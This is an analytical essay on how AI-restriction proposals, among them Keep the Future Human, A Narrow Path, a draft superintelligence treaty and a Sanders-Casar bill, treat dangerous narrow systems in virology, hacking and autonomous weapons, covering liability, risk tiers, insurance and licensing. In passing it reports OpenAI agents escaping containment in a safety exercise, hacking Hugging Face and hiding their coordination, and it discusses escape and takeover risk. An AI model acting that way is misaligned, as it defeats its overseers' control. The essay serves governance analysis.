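# How proposals to restrict AI to tools and narrow systems treat weapons, cyber and biology

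## What the proposals restrict, and why dangerous narrow systems are a hard case

Since 2024, researchers, campaigners and two members of the United States Congress have published plans to stop or tightly restrict the most powerful kinds of artificial intelligence. The plans differ in legal form and severity, but they restrict much the same systems, those that can handle almost any intellectual task, act without supervision and outperform people. They leave tools and specialised programs largely free. Most specialised programs deserve that freedom, but a few work in fields where one success could kill a great many people or shut down a country's hospitals. The clearest cases are biology, computer security and weapons. How the plans would treat these programs is much less settled than how they would treat superintelligence.

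### The documents

Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (March 2025) makes the fullest case for building tools instead of general systems. Aguirre is a physicist and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technology. Aguirre urges governments to close the "gates" to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and to the superintelligence that would lie beyond it. To do this, Aguirre proposes public accounting of the computation that goes into AI, hard caps on that computation, heavier liability for the most dangerous systems, and tiered regulation.

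*A Narrow Path*, a campaign plan from the advocacy group ControlAI, aims in its first phase to keep anyone from building superintelligence for twenty years. Later phases would set up international institutions and then develop a science of AI that people can control. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, explained the plan in an October 2024 episode of the Future of Life Institute Podcast, *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, which includes a segment on the benefits of narrow AI. ControlAI's separate brief for national governments, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, proposes turning the existing AI safety institutes into regulators with the power to license.

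The draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues released it in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* in November 2025 and presented a shorter paper on it at a conference in 2026. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would forbid large training runs, track AI chips and restrict some AI research, potentially for decades.

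Only the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has reached a legislature. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it on 23 September 2026. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause work on advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has staff and rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced systems. The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Associated Press report *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026).

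*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a research programme rather than a law. The programme aims to build what the paper calls Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own and takes no actions. It belongs to an older line of thought about building AI as a tool, and this section includes it because it aims to achieve through engineering some of what the other proposals seek through legislation.

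### Narrow and general, passive and autonomous

Aguirre calls a system narrow if its developers deliberately train it for a particular task or small set of tasks, and it needs retraining before it can do anything else. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins, is narrow. A general system performs a wide range of tasks, including ones nobody specifically trained it for. ChatGPT, for example, can use the same model to write code, read images and discuss history.

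How narrow a system is doesn't determine how much it does by itself. AlphaFold returns a protein structure, and a scientist decides what to do with it. A self-driving car is about as narrow, since it only drives, but it brakes and turns without anyone approving each move. A chatbot mostly supplies information and leaves the acting to its user, though companies also build the same models into agents, meaning software that takes actions itself. Aguirre treats autonomy as a spectrum from passive tools to autonomous agents.

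"Tool AI" includes systems on both sides of each distinction. It means AI that remains an instrument under human control and lacks at least one of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. AlphaFold, the car and a chatbot with broad but modest abilities all qualify.

### When a rule acts, and what sets it off

The plans use three legal instruments, which differ in when they apply. Liability applies after harm, when the victim sues and a court makes the developer pay. Under fault-based liability the victim must prove carelessness or intent, while under strict liability the harm is enough. Aguirre wants strict liability for systems that combine all three properties. The prospect of paying later is supposed to make developers careful now, and for ordinary accidents it often does. It works less well when the damage would exceed anything the company could pay, as it would in a pandemic.

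Under licensing, a developer must get permission before training, running or deploying a system, and the regulator can refuse. ControlAI's brief proposes separate licences for training large models, for operating large data centres and for building applications on a model that already has a licence.

A prohibition bans an activity without offering any way to get permission. The Sanders and Casar bill prohibits superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for some violations. For advanced AI, the bill combines a prohibition that has an end date, which it calls a pause, with a licence that follows, which it calls a charter.

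Each rule also needs a trigger, the fact about a system that makes the rule apply. The most common trigger is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which engineers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). Aguirre estimates that leading models of early 2025 took roughly 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, which would take everyone on Earth around a billion years if each person did one calculation every five seconds without rest. ControlAI's brief would require a licence for training above 10^25 FLOP, and the bill's pause starts at the same figure. Scher and colleagues would set lower thresholds, banning training above 10^24 FLOP and requiring approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24.

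Compute is a popular trigger for restrictions because regulators can know it before anyone knows what the finished model can do, and because very large training runs need thousands of expensive chips that inspectors can find. But compute is a proxy, and its relationship to capability changes over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of capability fall threefold every year, which is one reason they want to restrict research as well as training. For dangerous narrow systems, a worse problem is that compute measures the size of a training run, not its subject matter. In *Engineering the future*, the chapter on tools in *Keep The Future Human*, Aguirre observes that some of the most capable systems, including ones for scientific prediction, are superhuman at their tasks but fall well within the proposed limits. Aguirre presents this as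 a benefit, which it is for most of science.

A regulator can also ask for a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. For a self-driving car, the objective might be a maximum rate of fatal crashes. The argument would be that the car stays within that rate, the evidence would come from test drives and simulations, and the scope might be motorways in dry weather. For AI more broadly, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) expects safety cases to combine experiments and mathematical argument with what it calls negative evidence, such as a motivated team of attackers failing to break the safeguards. Aguirre wants the safety case to include the probability of a failure and a reason to believe that figure.

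What a safety case protects against depends on its objective. ControlAI's brief describes safety cases as robust arguments for why the AI won't use the capabilities of concern, and this description doesn't mention the AI's users. The argument is almost too easy to make for a model that only answers questions, because the person reading the answer is the one who uses the model's knowledge of viruses.

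### Escape risk and misuse risk

Escape risk is the danger that humans lose control of an AI system, for instance because it resists shutdown, copies itself elsewhere or pursues aims nobody gave it. Misuse risk is the danger that someone who intends harm uses a system that does what they ask.

The proposals are mainly meant to prevent AI from escaping human control. Scher and colleagues write that their primary motive is the risk of misalignment and AI takeover. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office announced the bill in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, and gave its purpose as preventing the construction of "machines humans cannot control". The office also cited a recent incident, which Axios summarises in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), in which OpenAI agents broke out of containment during a safety exercise, hacked the model-sharing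 platform Hugging Face, and tried to hide their coordination.

Narrowness does protect against a system escaping human control. To escape, a system would have to understand the people overseeing it, plan over a long period, get hold of computers or money, and handle unexpected problems. AlphaFold can't do any of this, and it can affect the world only through the protein structures it predicts. Bengio and colleagues therefore list confining an AI's knowledge to one domain as a way to reduce risk, along with limiting the actions it can take and how far ahead it can plan.

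Misuse doesn't require those general abilities in the machine, because the human has the goal, makes the plan, pays for the laboratory and does the work. The system only has to supply what the human lacks. Aguirre uses the example of chemical weapons. A rich person with bad intentions could in principle hire a team of chemists today, but would have to find them and persuade them to do something plainly illegal and dangerous. AI could remove that obstacle by offering what Aguirre calls "high capability plus high loyalty" to a very broad range of people. A system's loyalty is therefore a large part of the misuse problem, although it is desirable when the worry is escape.

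Predictability is also less reassuring when a narrow system works in a dangerous field. On Aguirre's account, narrow AI has a predictable scope and predictable behaviour, but its results can still surprise. A chess program may find a move no grandmaster would have found, but it will still only play chess, and no chess move can hurt anyone. In virology, an unforeseen result within the subject may itself be dangerous.

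Aguirre concedes in a parenthesis that being more of a tool does not make a system inherently safe, only not inherently unsafe: "consider a chainsaw, versus a pet tiger". A tiger can turn on even a careful owner, whereas a chainsaw does harm only through the person holding it. The comparison captures the difference between escape and misuse, but it understates the danger of AI tools, because a chainsaw can harm only people nearby and nobody can email copies of it to a thousand strangers. Aguirre also says that once developers release a powerful model for anyone to modify, users can probably remove its safety measures. The chapter's answer to whether society can manage such tools at all is "a clear...maybe". Aguirre proposes strong restrictions on what developers may release to the public, like those on the details of nuclear and explosive technology.

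Scher and colleagues explain most frankly why the main barrier is not aimed at dangerous narrow systems. They accept that malicious use of AI for cyberattacks or new biological weapons could bring unprecedented catastrophe, but they think humanity could probably survive that, whereas it could not recover from an AI that permanently disempowered people. Anyone who shares their estimate of the takeover risk should probably agree that it is the higher priority. A decent practical argument also supports their choice. States already have laws on dangerous pathogens, computer crime and armed conflict, and a treaty against superintelligence need not replace them all.

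But the ranking does not justify leaving dangerous narrow systems unrestricted. A catastrophe that humanity survives can still kill millions, and forbidding the larger danger does not require permitting the smaller one. Scher and colleagues give biological weapons as a possible case where attack is cheap and defence infeasibly difficult. They use the example to argue for halting superintelligence, but it applies equally to a specialised model that helps someone make the weapon. They also list strong controls on misuse among the possible conditions for lifting the halt. Narrow models would be available in the meantime, under an exemption for "safe, application-specific AI" that depends heavily on what counts as safe.

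Hacking is part of both risks. Criminals want AI systems that can break into computers, and an AI system would need the same ability to escape, as the Hugging Face agents showed. A rule written to prevent escape can therefore also cover hacking tools, almost by accident. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the Sanders and Casar bill lists six "precursor" traits of superintelligence, any one of which is enough to outlaw a system, and one of them is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers.

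### Three test systems

The proposals can be compared by applying each to the same three hypothetical systems, one each from weapons, cyber and biology. All three are high-consequence narrow systems, meaning that they do few things but their misuse or failure could cause mass harm.

The virology model only answers questions, at the level of an experienced laboratory virologist. It doesn't operate equipment, contact anyone or start projects. Its answers can speed up work on a vaccine or a weapon, depending on who is asking.

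The hacking system searches software and networks for flaws and exploits the ones it finds, without anyone approving any step. A hospital could use it to test its own defences, and a criminal gang could use it to attack the hospital.

The weapon is an armed drone that picks a target from its sensor data after launch and attacks without an operator's confirmation. Its usual buyer is a government, and most of the proposals rely on governments for enforcement.

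None of the three systems is general, so none has all three properties that worry Aguirre most. The virology model has expertise without autonomy. The hacking system has both, and Keep The Future Human warns that systems with two of the three properties carry higher risk and will take major effort to manage. The hacking system is also the most idealised of the three systems, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on general models. A regulator may seldom meet a capable hacking system that can only hack.

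The drone has autonomy and needs little else. "Misuse" also describes its dangers poorly, because its owner bought it to do harm, and the worry is as much about whether it will select the wrong targets as about who will launch it. Aguirre's chapter on tools covers weapons in one sentence, stating that any AI used in weaponry and command systems must be trustworthy and secure, "which current AI simply is not".

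## Liability and safety tiers in Keep the Future Human

Most of the rules Aguirre proposes are graduated. The chapter *How to not build AGI* combines four measures. Compute reports and compute caps depend on a system's size, while liability and safety tiers depend mainly on its autonomy, generality and intelligence. Liability and the tiers combine those properties differently, so a narrow system can avoid the strictest liability and still need a regulator's approval.

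### The three-property test

Aguirre's test counts how many of the three properties a system has to a high degree. The *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human* set a threshold for each.

A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out multi-step tasks, or take complex actions with real-world effects, without much human oversight. Self-driving cars, robots and financial trading bots qualify, but image classifiers and GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, don't. The threshold also covers any system that someone could easily make autonomous, so a developer can't avoid it by leaving out the software that turns a capable chatbot into an agent.

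A system is strongly general if it has a wide scope, performs tasks that nobody deliberately trained it for, and can learn new ones. GPT-4 meets this definition, as does MuZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself Go, chess and dozens of video games. AlphaFold, self-driving cars and image generators do not meet it.

Keep the Future Human defines a system's intelligence as strong if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best. A general system must match them across a broad range of tasks. AlphaFold, MuZero and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 meet this standard, but GPT-4 and Siri do not.

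AlphaFold therefore has one strong property, intelligence. A self-driving car always has autonomy, and it gains intelligence once it drives as well as an expert. The test thus gives an excellent self-driving car more strong properties than a mediocre one, which is slightly perverse because most people would rather share the road with the excellent car.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) adopts the test, reproducing Aguirre's diagram of the three overlapping properties and sorting systems by it. AlphaFold has only intelligence and a robotic lawn mower has only autonomy, and both are easy to control. A future car that outperformed every human driver would have autonomy and intelligence, but its risk of escaping control would be negligible because it wouldn't be general. More than a hundred contributors from 13 countries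 worked on the document, but its endorsement isn't wholly independent because Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which published Aguirre's essay, sat on the steering committee.

The assessment of the car covers only the risk of humans losing control of AI. The car could still run people over, and a software flaw in a million cars would be a familiar kind of public danger.

The Singapore Consensus also lists methods for limiting each property. For generality, it includes machine unlearning, which suppresses a model's knowledge of a dangerous field such as biohazards. Unlearning makes a general model slightly less general and much less dangerous. But a model that knew only about biohazards would be far less general and still dangerous. The three-property test measures how many fields a system covers, but not how dangerous those fields are.

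Narrowness is also harder to define than the examples suggest. In the chapter on tools, Aguirre says that driving is only nominally a narrow task, because a car needs wide knowledge of the world to be reliable enough, and that pushing hard on one property tends to raise the others. Aguirre also expects that companies with a fixed compute budget might spend half of it on a general model and half on training that model to superhuman skill in a few tasks. Such a hybrid would count as general and a model with only the specialist skills would count as narrow, even if both gave identical answers about viruses.

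### Reporting lines and compute caps

Aguirre would make developers report any model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train or that runs at more than 10^18 FLOP per second. In early 2025, that speed required about a hundred of Nvidia's newest chips, worth around $5 million. Developers would at first submit good-faith estimates every quarter, and would later have to attach cryptographic proof of the totals to each of a model's outputs. He would also cap training at 10^27 FLOP and operation at 10^20 FLOP per second. As of March 2025, no system had reached the training cap.

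AlphaFold falls far below both training thresholds. Aguirre estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP and that training AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth of that, or roughly 2 × 10^20 FLOP. This is fifty thousand times below the reporting line and five million times below the cap.

The counting rules in the appendixes cover some narrow systems. A developer must count all the computation behind a model. For a fine-tuned model, which is an existing model given some extra training, the total includes the original training. For a small model trained on a large model's output, it includes the computation behind the large model. A specialised hacking model made by fine-tuning a frontier model would therefore go on the register even if the fine-tuning was brief, but a small specialised model trained from scratch would not.

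Governments would also need to revise the caps often. Aguirre cites a study in which the computation needed to reach a given level of performance at image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the most capable systems followed the same trend, governments would have to lower the cap tenfold every two and a half years to hold capability steady. Aguirre accepts that a compute limit would then not be useful for very long.

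### Strict liability and the ways out of it

Appendix C would classify the creation and operation of highly general, capable and autonomous AI as "abnormally dangerous", the term American courts use for activities such as blasting. Liability would be strict, and also joint and several, so a victim could collect full damages from any responsible company, and the companies would then divide the cost among themselves. This is useful in AI, where one company may train a model, another adapt it and a third host it. The rule would apply to companies that create, provide or host a system, but not to its end users.

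Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. Courts could also issue injunctions ordering a company to stop training or running a system. Aguirre makes public danger the condition for an injunction and does not mention generality, so a court could in principle halt a dangerous narrow system too, if someone found out about the system in time and brought a case.

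A developer can escape strict liability through any of five safe harbours. The system must be one of the following:

- small, with at most a tenth of the computation that the caps allow, which means 10^26 FLOP for training at the proposed figures
- weak, meaning roughly below human experts at its intended tasks
- narrow, with a fixed and quite limited set of tasks that its developer designed and trained it for
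- passive, with very little ability to act or complete complex tasks without direct human involvement, even after modest modification
- safe, secure and controllable, either by proof or because a risk analysis finds a negligible level of expected harm

Developers who qualify for a safe harbour return to ordinary liability, which in the United States is mostly fault-based. To claim the safe harbour for small systems, a developer only has to supply credible estimates of computation. To claim the others, a developer must prepare a safety case and get it approved by a government agency or an auditor credentialed by one.

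Only the last safe harbour concerns how much harm the system might cause. The other four concern how the developer built it, and meeting any one of the five is enough for an exemption. The maker of a hacking system could show, with strong evidence, that it does nothing except find and exploit flaws in software. The auditor would have to agree that the system is narrow, and it would be exempt even though its safety case accurately describes the danger.

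Aguirre considers fault-based liability inadequate for AI. Fault is hard to trace because the systems are complex, nobody fully understands how they work, and many parties may have contributed. Lawsuits take years and tend to end in fines that large companies hardly notice. Most of these complaints don't depend on a system being general, since a neural network trained only on viral genomes is also hard to understand. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes the same obstacle for AI as a whole, saying that complexity can make the facts of negligence so unclear that an injured person can't meet the burden of proof.

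The exemption for narrow systems still has a sensible purpose. Aguirre wants liability to steer companies away from AGI, and exempting narrow tools from strict liability gives companies a reason to build them instead. This works well when the narrow system is a safer way to do the same job, such as a program that reads X-rays in place of an autonomous general AI doctor, but badly when the narrow system is itself dangerous.

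### The five risk tiers

Appendix D sorts systems into five risk tiers, RT-0 to RT-4. The examples in the last column follow from Aguirre's thresholds, though the leading agents of 2026 came after the essay.

| Tier | Trigger | Before training | Before deployment | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing | Siri |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on risk and use; possibly a safety case that national authorities approve | AlphaFold, GPT-4 |
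| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with the developer's national authority | Safety case that keeps the risk of major harm below an authorised level, plus independent audits; national authorities approve both | Expert-level self-driving car, MuZero |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | National authority approves a safety and security plan | Safety case guaranteeing bounded risk, plus cybersecurity, controllability, a kill switch nobody can remove, alignment with human values, and robustness to malicious use | Leading general agents of 2026, arguably |
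| RT-4 | Above 10^27 FLOP or 10^20 FLOP per second | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap | Prohibited on the same terms | None in March 2025 |

The liability rules and the tiers treat self-driving cars very differently. Aguirre cites the self-driving car as a system that would keep its existing regulation but face no enhanced liability, because it is narrow. Under the tiers, an expert-level car has two strong properties and belongs in RT-2. Its developer would have to register before training, convince regulators that the risk of major harm is acceptably low, and submit to independent audits. The audits include red-teaming, in which testers attack the system both with and without access to its internal workings. The hacking system would also face ordinary liability but demanding regulation, as would the armed drone if it performed at expert level.

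For high-consequence narrow systems, the tiers are clearly a better instrument than liability. An RT-2 safety case has to address major harm, so proving that the system does only one thing isn't enough. But liability would come first. Aguirre proposes it partly because legislators can clarify it quickly, whereas the European Union's AI Act took about three and a half years from proposal to entry into force. Until regulators set up the tiers, a dangerous narrow system would face only the fault-based liability that Aguirre considers inadequate, plus any older laws that cover its field.

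Counting properties can also put a program that plays Go in a higher tier than a biology model. MuZero appears on Aguirre's lists as both general and intelligent, which places it in RT-2. A biology model that only answers questions is strong in intelligence alone, so it falls in RT-1, where its developer needs no permission to train it and may need none to deploy it. Aguirre suggests in a footnote that an expert virology system should probably go in a higher tier. Regulators can ask for a safety case for an RT-1 system "based on risk and use", but they first have to know that the system exists, and registration begins only at RT-2.

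*Keep the Future Human* explicitly requires robustness to malicious use only at RT-3. Generality defines that tier, so the requirement excludes narrow systems, even high-consequence ones. A regulator could reasonably require the same robustness at RT-2, because criminal use of a system can cause major harm.

RT-3 systems now exist. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues report that frontier systems have become more autonomous, general and intelligent, and that this has coincided with their use in crimes such as automated cyberattacks. Under Aguirre's scheme, the leading developers would now need approval before training, but a competing specialist system that is equally capable in one dangerous field could be one or two tiers lower.

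### Explosives, infectious agents and tigers

Aguirre justifies higher liability for more dangerous AI with a precedent that fits narrow systems better than it fits AGI. Regulation and court decisions have established strict liability for transporting explosives, petrol, poisons, infectious agents and radioactive waste. The law singles out these materials because of the harm they can cause if released, even though none of them is intelligent, general or able to act on its own.

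Explosives would easily qualify for the safe harbours in Appendix C if these covered more than AI, because they are weak, narrow and passive. Yet the law can hold the person responsible for explosives strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of fault. Aguirre notes in another footnote that strict liability also applies to wild animals, such as the tiger in the earlier comparison of tools with pets. His liability regime adopts the rule for dangerous things that have aims of their own, as a tiger does, but not the rule for dangerous things that have none, such as dynamite.

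Legislators could fix this and keep the three-property test by listing fields in which being narrow and passive does not exempt a system. That list would be harder to write than one for hazardous cargo. A chemist can identify nitroglycerine, but vaccine research and weapons can draw on the same knowledge of viral proteins. The precedent also concerns materials that escape and cause damage, whereas the worry about a virology model is mostly that someone will use it to cause harm deliberately. Liability is a harder legal question for a company that sells poison to a murderer than for one whose tanker overturns.

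Some proposals already sort AI by danger instead of generality. *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI*, from the Institute for Law & AI, recommends strict liability for a subset of AI harms. It would ease the rules for technologies that prove safer, possibly including future autonomous vehicles, and strengthen oversight of AI agents and cyber risks. Legal scholar Gabriel Weil's framework, outlined in the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, goes further by requiring developers to carry liability insurance that scales with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. Appendices C and D treat a self-driving car and an automated hacking system alike, but either of these approaches could distinguish them.

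*Law Proofing the Future* says strict liability for physical harm is possible and perhaps even desirable, but that tort law has mostly moved away from it. It argues that private insurance, of the kind people hold for car accidents and medical bills, would compensate victims of unexpected AI harms more efficiently. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability could dramatically raise what people pay to insure themselves against injury. If the extra cost exceeded the gain in safety, strict liability would hurt the people it is meant to protect. Both arguments suit frequent, moderate injuries better than catastrophes, because private insurance depends on most policyholders not claiming at once.

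### When the harm exceeds what a firm can pay

Extending strict liability to dangerous narrow systems would still give companies too little financial reason to prevent harms far larger than their assets, because a company can lose only what it owns. Suppose a company with $50 million in assets runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of causing $10 billion of harm. The expected harm is $10 million, but the company's expected payout is a thousandth of its assets, or $50,000. A $1 million precaution that halved the risk would reduce the expected harm to the public by $5 million but save the company only $25,000, so a company that cared only about money would not take it.

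Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof because it can't pay for all the harm it might cause. The economist Steven Shavell showed that parties disregard any liability beyond their assets. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) applies this point to start-ups that sell automated legal advice to thousands of users. Making liability strict hardly helps. If victims had an even chance of proving fault, the company's expected payout would be $25,000 under fault-based liability and $50,000 under strict liability, which is still only one two-hundredth of the expected harm.

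Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, judges that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could almost certainly pay $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company, but that many start-ups probably could not. Trout had expected the judgment-proof problem, in which companies cannot pay the damages they owe, to be the main weakness of liability in frontier AI, but came to think that the race for market share, overconfident founders and neglect of safety research distort decisions at least as much. Trout doubts that the heads of OpenAI or xAI would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash.

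That conclusion is less reassuring for narrow systems. Training a model the size of AlphaFold takes a tiny fraction of the computation needed for a frontier model, so a start-up or a university laboratory can afford it. The developers of dangerous narrow systems may therefore be much poorer than the companies Trout has in mind, and much more like the company in the example.

The standard reply is compulsory insurance. It has to be compulsory because a company has no reason to buy protection against debts it could never pay. If the company in the example had to insure the full $10 billion, a fair premium would be at least $10 million, and the precaution that halved the risk would save it about $5 million, provided the insurer could see that the company had taken it. Trout points to studies of environmental damage that found strong evidence of the judgment-proof effect and some evidence that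 compulsory insurance reduces it. Existing policies would not provide the necessary cover, since they almost certainly exclude failures of critical infrastructure and warlike acts. Trout also limits the argument to accidents, because injurers can't buy insurance for deliberate attacks.

Insurance also can't cover the largest disasters. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, which is 800 times Trout's $20 billion. Friedman would make the other frontier companies pay whatever the responsible one can't, in proportion to their riskiness, so that each has a reason to monitor the rest. This is a clever solution for large companies, but it works poorly for narrow systems. A formula based on computation, model size and revenue would give a small virology company a very low risk rating,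 and such a company might not count as a frontier firm. Friedman also concedes that the scheme would do little if courts rarely find companies liable, and Aguirre's safe harbours would make findings of liability less likely for narrow systems.

*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes catastrophe bonds because insurers have no record of past AI disasters to base prices on. The money would come from investors, who earn high interest but lose their capital if a defined disaster happens. If five large AI companies each paid about $10 million a year, the bonds could provide $350 million to $500 million of cover. At most, that would pay for a twentieth of the harm in the example. The pricing may be more valuable than the cover, since each company's payments would rise or fall with an independent rating of its safety.

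Some harms are too large for any fund to compensate. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil calls them "practically non-compensable" and includes extinction, the collapse of the legal system, and an accident that kills a million people. He proposes charging for the risk earlier, through punitive damages when a smaller harm shows that something much worse could have happened. LawAI acknowledges that courts would find it very hard to estimate a catastrophe that didn't happen. The remedy also works only if smaller harms come first. Hacking systems would probably cause many of these, but a pandemic could be the first harm a virology model causes.

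Personal liability is not limited by a company's assets, because the director of a bankrupt company can still go to prison. It is the strongest of the replies for a small developer, and Aguirre's plan includes it, but only within the special regime for AGI. Executives whose system qualifies as narrow would face only the personal liability that existing law imposes.

Aguirre argues that liability "is not the right mechanism" for preventing large-scale risk to the public, and that AI will need comprehensive regulation by empowered agencies, as aviation and medicines do. This seems right, especially for dangerous narrow systems, whose developers may have little money and whose worst accidents may leave nobody able to pay. How well the plan controls these systems therefore depends a lot on which tiers it puts them in.

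### Public release and forbidden development

Aguirre would not exempt open-weight models, whose developers publish the numbers that determine how the model behaves, from safety criteria. He argues that regulators should assume users will remove any guardrail they can. Regulators should also assume that even closed models will spread, unless there is very strong evidence that they will stay secure.

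Later evidence supports this pessimism about guardrails. The Singapore Consensus reports that open-weight models trail the frontier by an estimated 3 to 12 months, and that the best methods for durably removing knowledge from a model withstand only several hundred steps of hostile retraining. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data works better. In one experiment, it made a model more than ten times as resistant to relearning about biohazards as methods applied after training did. Filtering suits general models, which can do without the material, but the maker of an expert virology model could not filter out virology.

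Read literally, Aguirre's tiers would effectively ban publishing the weights of an RT-2 system. The developer needs approval "wherever the model can be used", and people can use a downloadable model anywhere, so every national authority would have to consent. An RT-1 system would face the same requirement only if regulators decided that its risk called for a safety case. Keep the Future Human also calls for strong limits on public release, but neither the liability rules nor the tiers contain a separate rule for when those limits apply. Aguirre sees the limits as a way to gain time, since any level of AI capability is likely to spread in the long run and society will eventually need defences against it.

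Outright bans play a small part in the plan, although Aguirre also endorses ControlAI's plan, which relies on them heavily. Apart from the compute caps, the clearest ban is in a footnote, where Aguirre says it would be wise to forbid development that is "intrinsically dangerous". The examples are systems that replicate and evolve, systems designed to escape confinement, systems that can improve themselves autonomously, and deliberately deceptive or malicious AI. Such a ban would apply to narrow systems as well as general ones, including a program that only copies itself from one computer to the next. But most of the examples describe software that is hard to contain, and a virology model that only answers questions fits none of them.

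## Licences and forbidden capabilities in A Narrow Path

ControlAI relies on bans much more than Aguirre does. *A Narrow Path* aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence for twenty years. To that end, ControlAI's policy papers propose licences for large models and data centres, plus four prohibitions that apply to AI of any size. The licences would rarely affect a small specialised model, but the prohibitions could. In particular, the ban on "unbounded" AI might stop a dangerous narrow system before anyone built it. How much the ban would stop depends on what counts as a "capability of concern", a term ControlAI leaves largely undefined.

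### Three licences

ControlAI's brief for national governments proposes three licences, all tied to large-scale computing.

| Licence | Who needs it | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers training a model above 10^25 FLOP | Present a detailed plan for reducing risks, including how they would shut down a system that poses an unacceptable risk |
| Compute | Cloud providers and data centres running above 10^17 FLOP per second | Track their hardware and check who their customers are |
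| Application | Developers building on a licensed model | Keep any changes to the model within the safety rules; approval is automatic if capabilities don't rise significantly |

The training licence would make the voluntary safety commitments that AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul legally binding, by requiring an applicant's plan to match them. A new AI Safety Board, advised by scientists, would set the thresholds and could order a company to shut down a model or an application. ControlAI's *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), a submission to the White House, adapts the scheme for the United States. Commissioners from both parties would run the regulator, and the companies it oversees could fund it through fees, as drug companies help fund the Food and Drug Administration.

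The compute licence makes it harder to train a large model in secret. A data centre needs one if it can run faster than 10^17 FLOP per second. At exactly that speed, the 10^25 operations that call for a training licence would take 10^8 seconds, or a little over three years. Miotti explained the reasoning on the Future of Life Institute Podcast by comparison with nuclear weapons. If governments also cap the total computing power of each data centre, a company that decides to break the rules must first smuggle in more chips and then train for years. Inspectors can calculate in advance how long they would have to catch it.

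Narrow systems take far less time to train. By Aguirre's estimate of the computation behind AlphaFold, a data centre just under the licensing threshold of 10^17 FLOP per second could train it in 33 minutes. Many developers would use a licensed data centre anyway, since Aguirre's figures imply that about ten of Nvidia's newest chips were enough to reach the threshold in early 2025. The operator would then have to identify its customer, but could do so without learning that the customer's model was about viruses.

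Miotti accepts that compute is only a proxy, so the plan adds another trigger. Regulators would test AI systems against people who do remote work, and any system that outperformed those workers would face the same rules as one that had crossed the compute threshold. This would catch a general model that needed surprisingly little training, but it would miss a program with more knowledge of virology than any remote worker if that program couldn't do routine office tasks.

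The application licence comes closest to covering specialised AI, because many specialised products are general models with some extra training. Automatic approval is a sensible way to spare thousands of harmless products, but a developer can make a model more dangerous without making it more capable, by training it to stop refusing harmful requests. The American submission is stricter, since developers would have to declare each application's purpose and sector, approval would be automatic only for applications that closely resembled licensed ones, and the model would still need any approval its sector requires. ControlAI wanted to stop companies from building a dangerous general model and then seeking approval for a single narrow use. But a virology model trained from scratch isn't an application of a licensed model, so its developer wouldn't need an application licence.

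### Four prohibitions

Only the prohibitions in ControlAI's scheme would apply to small models that fall below the compute thresholds. A regulator could punish a violation by withdrawing the developer's licences, deleting the AI system or pursuing a criminal case. A small developer may have no licence to lose, so the penalties that matter for narrow systems are deletion and prosecution.

The ban on superintelligence forbids AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks. It doesn't apply to a system that surpasses humans in only one field, however dangerous the field.

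The ban on AIs improving AIs aims to prevent a runaway process in which AIs redesign AIs faster than people can follow. Miotti told the Future of Life Institute Podcast that ControlAI limited the ban to "found systems", meaning AI that developers grow by mathematical optimisation instead of writing it themselves. The rule would have barred OpenAI from using GPT-4 to help considerably with developing GPT-5. People could still improve AI themselves, use AI to design chips, or have it transcribe a meeting about AI development. The definition exempts ordinary software, but it is imprecise because it covers almost every useful AI system of the past decade, including AlphaFold. Even a harmless small network that tunes other small networks would break the rule. Miotti acknowledged in 2024 that OpenAI and Anthropic already used their models to speed up their engineers' work, and he would leave borderline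 cases to the courts.

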